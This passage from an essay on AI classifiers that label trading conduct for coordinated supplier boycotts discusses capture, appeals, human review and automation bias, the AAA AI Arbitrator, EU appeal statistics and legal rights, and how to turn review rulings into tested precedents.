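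This check appears weak in the coordination model. Suppose an honest classifier would condemn 80 percent of the wrongs done to a supplier. The patient buyer in the earlier example needed only 26 percent to be condemned, so a captured classifier could excuse two-thirds of those it would otherwise condemn before she would be better off leaving. The less patient buyer, who needed 58 percent, would leave once it excused a little over a quarter. The suppliers who most value the arrangement are therefore the easiest to exploit.

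A supplier would also find it hard to reject one corrupt label and keep following the rest. If she ships to a falsely condemned retailer on principle, other suppliers may conclude that she has given up on boycotts altogether, unless she can show that the label was corrupt. Published instructions and open weights would help her show this.

The check works better against false condemnations than against favouritism. Suppose again that the retailer has ten suppliers and gives in only if at least seven refuse its orders. If the captured classifier wrongly answers "forbidden", any four suppliers can defeat the boycott by continuing to ship. If it wrongly answers "permitted", seven suppliers must agree to refuse without a shared label, which is the problem they adopted the classifier to solve.

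Even the four suppliers may not act in time. If their agents follow the service automatically, the suppliers' staff may not notice that the retailer's orders are going unfilled.

A legal duty to follow the classifier would remove most of the remaining check. In the registration scheme that Hadfield proposes for AI models, commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to confirm that a model was registered. She suggests a similar duty for anyone who deals with an AI agent. Suspending a registration would then work as an "off-switch", because nobody could lawfully do business with the model or agent. This legal force makes the scheme effective, but it would be dangerous for labels of conduct, because a supplier who ignored a captured classifier would be breaking the law.

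Where use stays voluntary, suppliers could make it easier to leave the classifier's operator by agreeing in advance to switch together. Their terms of trade could name a second operator, under separate ownership, that keeps a copy of the rule, the weights and the public register. If 40 of 100 suppliers gave notice, for example, all 100 would switch to it on the same date, so nobody would have to leave alone. They would need to set this threshold carefully, because if it were too low, a large retailer could get rid of an honest classifier by pressing enough of its suppliers to give notice.

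## Appeal and human review

Switching operators is a drastic remedy for a single wrong label. Suppose that on day 28 the retailer sends its full debt of 3,000 to the account the creditor named. She has since closed that account, so her bank returns the money. On day 40 the debt still looks unpaid, so the classifier labels the retailer's new orders "forbidden" and its suppliers stop shipping.

The retailer appeals, and a human reviewer reads the bank's record and changes the label to "permitted". She also publishes her reason: a debtor who sends the full sum on time to the account the creditor named has complied until the creditor names another account. Publishing the reason corrects the rule as well as this retailer's label, so the next debtor whose payment bounces does not suffer the same mistake.

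Appeals also help keep suppliers taking part. Suppose the classifier catches half the wrongs done to a supplier, and appeals against mistaken "permitted" labels catch a fifth of the rest. Coverage then rises to 60 percent, slightly above the 58 percent that the less patient buyer needed in the coordination model. Creditors as well as debtors must therefore be able to appeal. A fair hearing may also matter in itself, as proper procedure did to the Turkana respondents.

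### Boycott now, review later?

Suppliers' agents can stop an order in seconds, but a review can take weeks. If the boycott costs the retailer 1,000 a day and the review takes three weeks, the retailer loses 21,000 over a debt of 3,000 that it tried to pay. The suppliers could wait for the result before refusing orders, but then every debtor would have a reason to appeal.

A review can delay punishment somewhat and still leave cheating deterred. With the earlier figures for Hadfield and Weingast's model, a seller who cheats one buyer saves 55. A joint boycott in the next period loses him 90 of profit, which is a cost of 81 today because he discounts profit by a tenth each period. If a review delays the boycott by three more periods, the cost is still 59, but a fourth lowers it to 53 and makes cheating profitable. This assumes that he cannot cheat again during the review and that he will still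 be in business when it ends.

How long to wait should also depend on how likely the label is to be wrong. Write q for that chance, L for the retailer's daily loss under a boycott, and B for the daily benefit to everyone else of putting pressure on a real debtor. Starting at once is better than waiting if

(1 − q)B > qL, which is the same as q < B / (B + L).

If L is four times B, the boycott should start at once only when the chance of error is below 20 percent. In Kohli's main test, unanimous panels were wrong 9 percent of the time and split panels 37 percent. At those rates, suppliers would act immediately on a unanimous "forbidden" verdict and wait for a person to review a split verdict.

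A provisional label is another way to act before the final decision. British construction law has a version of this, called adjudication, in which a quick decision binds the parties until a court or arbitrator settles the dispute. The law firm Brodies LLP warns in *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) that mistakes in such decisions still do harm, because they disrupt a firm's cash flow. While an appeal is pending, the suppliers could limit the harm by refusing the retailer credit but still selling it stock for advance payment.

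The retailer could also deposit the disputed 3,000 with the operator to suspend the boycott. The creditor would receive the money as soon as the retailer lost, so the retailer would gain very little from a hopeless appeal. A deposit doesn't help a firm that can't raise the money, and it suits disputes about debts better than disputes about bad faith.

Compensation could cover some of the remaining losses. If one in a hundred "forbidden" labels proved wrong and the average loss was 20,000, the operator would need to raise 200 for every such label. Few small creditors could afford that as a fee for complaining, so the operator would have to spread it over all users. Charging the suppliers who refused orders would be worse, because they would become reluctant to refuse any.

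### The AI Arbitrator

The closest working system comes from private dispute resolution. The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the system on its own past awards. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500 and the upper limit for claims at $25,000.

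The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. Both parties must consent to a preliminary decision by the AI. They file their arguments and documents, the system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. Filing costs $2,500, which would be out of proportion to the retailer's debt.

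Most of the time in this procedure is spent hearing the parties, so a faster model would hardly shorten it. The respondent has ten working days to answer the claim, each of the three rounds of submissions takes up to ten working days, and the award is due five working days after the deadline for comments on the summaries. The total is at most nine weeks, plus the comment stage.

The association claims savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and at least 35 percent in cost. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association has also claimed a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45. There was little evidence for either claim at first. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. At that point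 there was no record of how often arbitrators changed its drafts.

Expansion has also been limited. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide a commercial or construction dispute. The AI Arbitrator itself is due to expand next to insurance disputes between those who provide services and those who pay for them.

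The system has a weakness as a model for a public classifier because the parties see only part of the AI's work. They check the summaries, but according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A party has ten working days to request corrections to the signed award, but the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, not legal mistakes. The association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* allow a separate review of serious legal and factual errors, but only if both parties agree to it.

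An operator should publish the provisional label with its reasons and let the retailer respond. Brodies objects that parties who respond to a draft argue the same issues twice, which uses up the savings. This objection is weaker for a classifier, since most labels would go unchallenged and only those who appealed would argue twice.

Consent is harder to reproduce, because an arbitration award settles a dispute between two parties who chose the procedure, whereas a label affects hundreds of suppliers and a retailer that may not have agreed to any procedure. To establish consent, the suppliers would have to put the appeal procedure into their terms of trade before any dispute arose.

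### Reading a reversal rate

The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced the largest record of appeals against decisions that software often makes. Article 20 lets users complain to an online platform about its moderation decisions, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission has published totals for both routes, and Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for late 2025. The best-documented independent body is Appeals Centre Europe, whose results come from its *Transparency Report* (2025) and, for a later, partly overlapping period, from Euronews (2026).

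| Appeals | Period | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to platforms (Commission) | Since the right took effect | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to platforms (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, some only in part |
| Independent bodies (Commission) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | November 2024 to August 2025 | Over 1,500 | More than 75% |
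| Appeals Centre Europe, reported hate speech left online | April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,400 | 70% |

These percentages are not error rates, partly because some of the Centre's early reversals were default rulings for the user after the platform sent no content to review, as Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains. People also appeal more often when they think a decision is wrong. Suppose a classifier issues 10,000 labels and 200 are wrong. If half the people with wrong labels appeal, and 1 percent of those with correct labels do, reviewers receive 198 appeals and reverse 100 of them, or 51 percent, although 98 percent of all the labels were correct.

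A low reversal rate would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the labels are accurate or that reviewers approve whatever they see. To estimate the error rate, the operator would have to draw labeled cases at random and have people decide them without seeing the model's labels.

Europe's appeal bodies also depend heavily on the organisations they review. Appeals Centre Europe reports that in most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content. According to Courthouse News, its decisions do not bind platforms, although the law requires them to engage in good faith. A classifier's operator should have to give the appeal body the submitted facts, the instructions and the model version automatically, and a reversal should change the public register without the operator's approval. Suppliers' agents would then have to check the register again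 before each refusal, because otherwise they would continue the boycott after the label had been reversed.

### Rights to contest a machine's decision

Existing law would give the retailer little help. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. But the article protects only individuals, so a sole trader might be able to use it, while an incorporated retailer could not.

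For that sole trader, it might not matter that suppliers make the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a loan. A label that suppliers' agents follow automatically looks similar, though no court has applied the ruling to such a label.

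Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it. The right applies to significant decisions based on systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes credit scoring of individuals and some tools for courts and alternative dispute resolution, but it is unclear whether it covers a classifier of trading conduct. An explanation might help the retailer prepare an appeal, though the article does not require anyone to hear the appeal.

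The Digital Services Act goes further in that Article 20(6) forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question about this ban and how the Commission enforces it. Compliance is hard to check because a person who clicks "approve" on every case still satisfies the wording of the rule.

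### Do reviewers review?

People often accept a machine's answer when they are supposed to check it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent. Reviewers of written disputes may do better because they have more time and can look up the evidence.

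Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, fears that arbitrators will come to merely validate machine drafts. A Canadian case shows that an arbitrator's signature proves little about who did the reasoning. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, described in Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*, an arbitrator rejected a claim for unpaid fees in an award that cited nonexistent legal authorities. In April 2026 the claimants successfully argued that he had handed part of the decision to an AI tool, but the court refused to consider whether his legal reasoning was correct. American courts are similarly limited when they review awards, so judicial review can catch improper delegation without correcting bad reasoning.

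Whether human review reduces errors depends on which labels people review. The table shows the share of labels that are wrong after review for each of two hypothetical reviewers. One defers heavily to the model and catches 30 percent of its mistakes, and the other catches 80 percent. Both wrongly change 5 percent of correct labels.

| Labels reviewed | Wrong before review | Wrong after, 30% caught | Wrong after, 80% caught |
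|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 10% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Appealed labels only | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The deferential reviewer makes labels slightly less accurate overall when checking every one, but somewhat more accurate when checking only appeals, where half the labels are wrong. Appeals are therefore a better use of scarce reviewers than routine approval. An operator could reduce deference further by having reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict. It could also include deliberately wrong drafts in their work and count how many they catch.

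*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that human review had deep problems long before AI. Government agencies need expertise to regulate complex technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Reviewers compensate by checking procedure, such as whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and disclosed its evidence. They rarely check whether the agency was right. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that when he got confused, "I go with the agency", much as the radiologists deferred to the machine.

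The procedures then accumulate until they themselves hinder understanding. Caputo gives the example of a recent American air-quality standard. Changing one number took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

He thinks AI could make review cheaper by translating technical material, searching large records and identifying the assumptions behind a decision. Agencies would keep a dossier on each model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and an update that effectively amended a rule would require new procedure. Courts once deferred to agencies for their expertise, but would now defer to those that had properly audited their AI. Because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

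Audits would suit the operator of a classifier, which could never have people re-examine every label. They are poorly suited to individual appeals, because a model that is right 98 percent of the time may still have mislabeled the retailer who is appealing. Caputo's suggestion about searching the record is more useful for appeals. A model could identify that the label depends on no payment having been made, and the reviewer could check that against the bank's record in minutes. The model should point to evidence without recommending a result, because a recommendation would invite the deference that the appeal is meant to avoid, and a second model may share the first one's mistake.

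### Turning rulings into precedents

A ruling can guide later cases only if people can read it. The American Arbitration Association keeps its awards confidential. British construction adjudications are also confidential, which Brodies sees as an obstacle to training a model on them. The operator of a public classifier would have to publish the reviewer's reason and enough of the facts to show when that reason applies.

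It would also have to make the model follow the ruling, which is harder than adding it to the instructions. Precedents had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments. Where possible, the operator should put the ruling into code. For the bounced payment, a programmer could add a condition that the retailer sent the full sum on time to the named account and the creditor has not yet named another. A ruling about good faith can't be reduced to a condition like that, so the operator would have to give the model the ruling and test whether its verdicts changed in the right cases:

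| Test case | Correct label |
|---|---|
| The original facts in different words | Permitted |
| The bank returns the payment because it has frozen the creditor's account by mistake | Permitted |
| The retailer mistypes the account number | Forbidden |
| The retailer sends half the sum, and the bank returns it | Forbidden |
| The creditor names a new account on day 32, and the retailer does nothing | Forbidden |

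The operator should run each case with and without the ruling in the model's instructions. If the ruling makes the model answer "permitted" more often in the first two cases but not in the other three, the model is applying the reason. If "permitted" becomes more common in all five, the model is excusing returned payments regardless of the reason. If the model made no mistakes on 60 varied cases, the operator could be about 95 percent confident that it misapplies the ruling in fewer than 5 percent of similar cases. The operator should also rerun older settled cases to check whether the new ruling has changed the model's answers.

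The rules could still become biased if one side appeals more often than the other. A large retailer can afford to contest every "forbidden" label, while a small creditor may not bother to contest a mistaken "permitted" label. If debtors bring nine appeals in ten, most rulings will be about new exceptions for debtors. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that platforms left online as well as content they removed, and campaign groups submit many of the complaints about hate speech. A trade association could bring appeals for small creditors in the same way.

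Reviewers make mistakes too, and a model that follows precedent will repeat a bad ruling in every similar case. The operator could immediately apply each ruling to the retailer that appealed, but wait thirty days before applying it to anyone else. During that time, other traders could object, and a second reviewer who had not seen the first reviewer's reasons could decide the same case.
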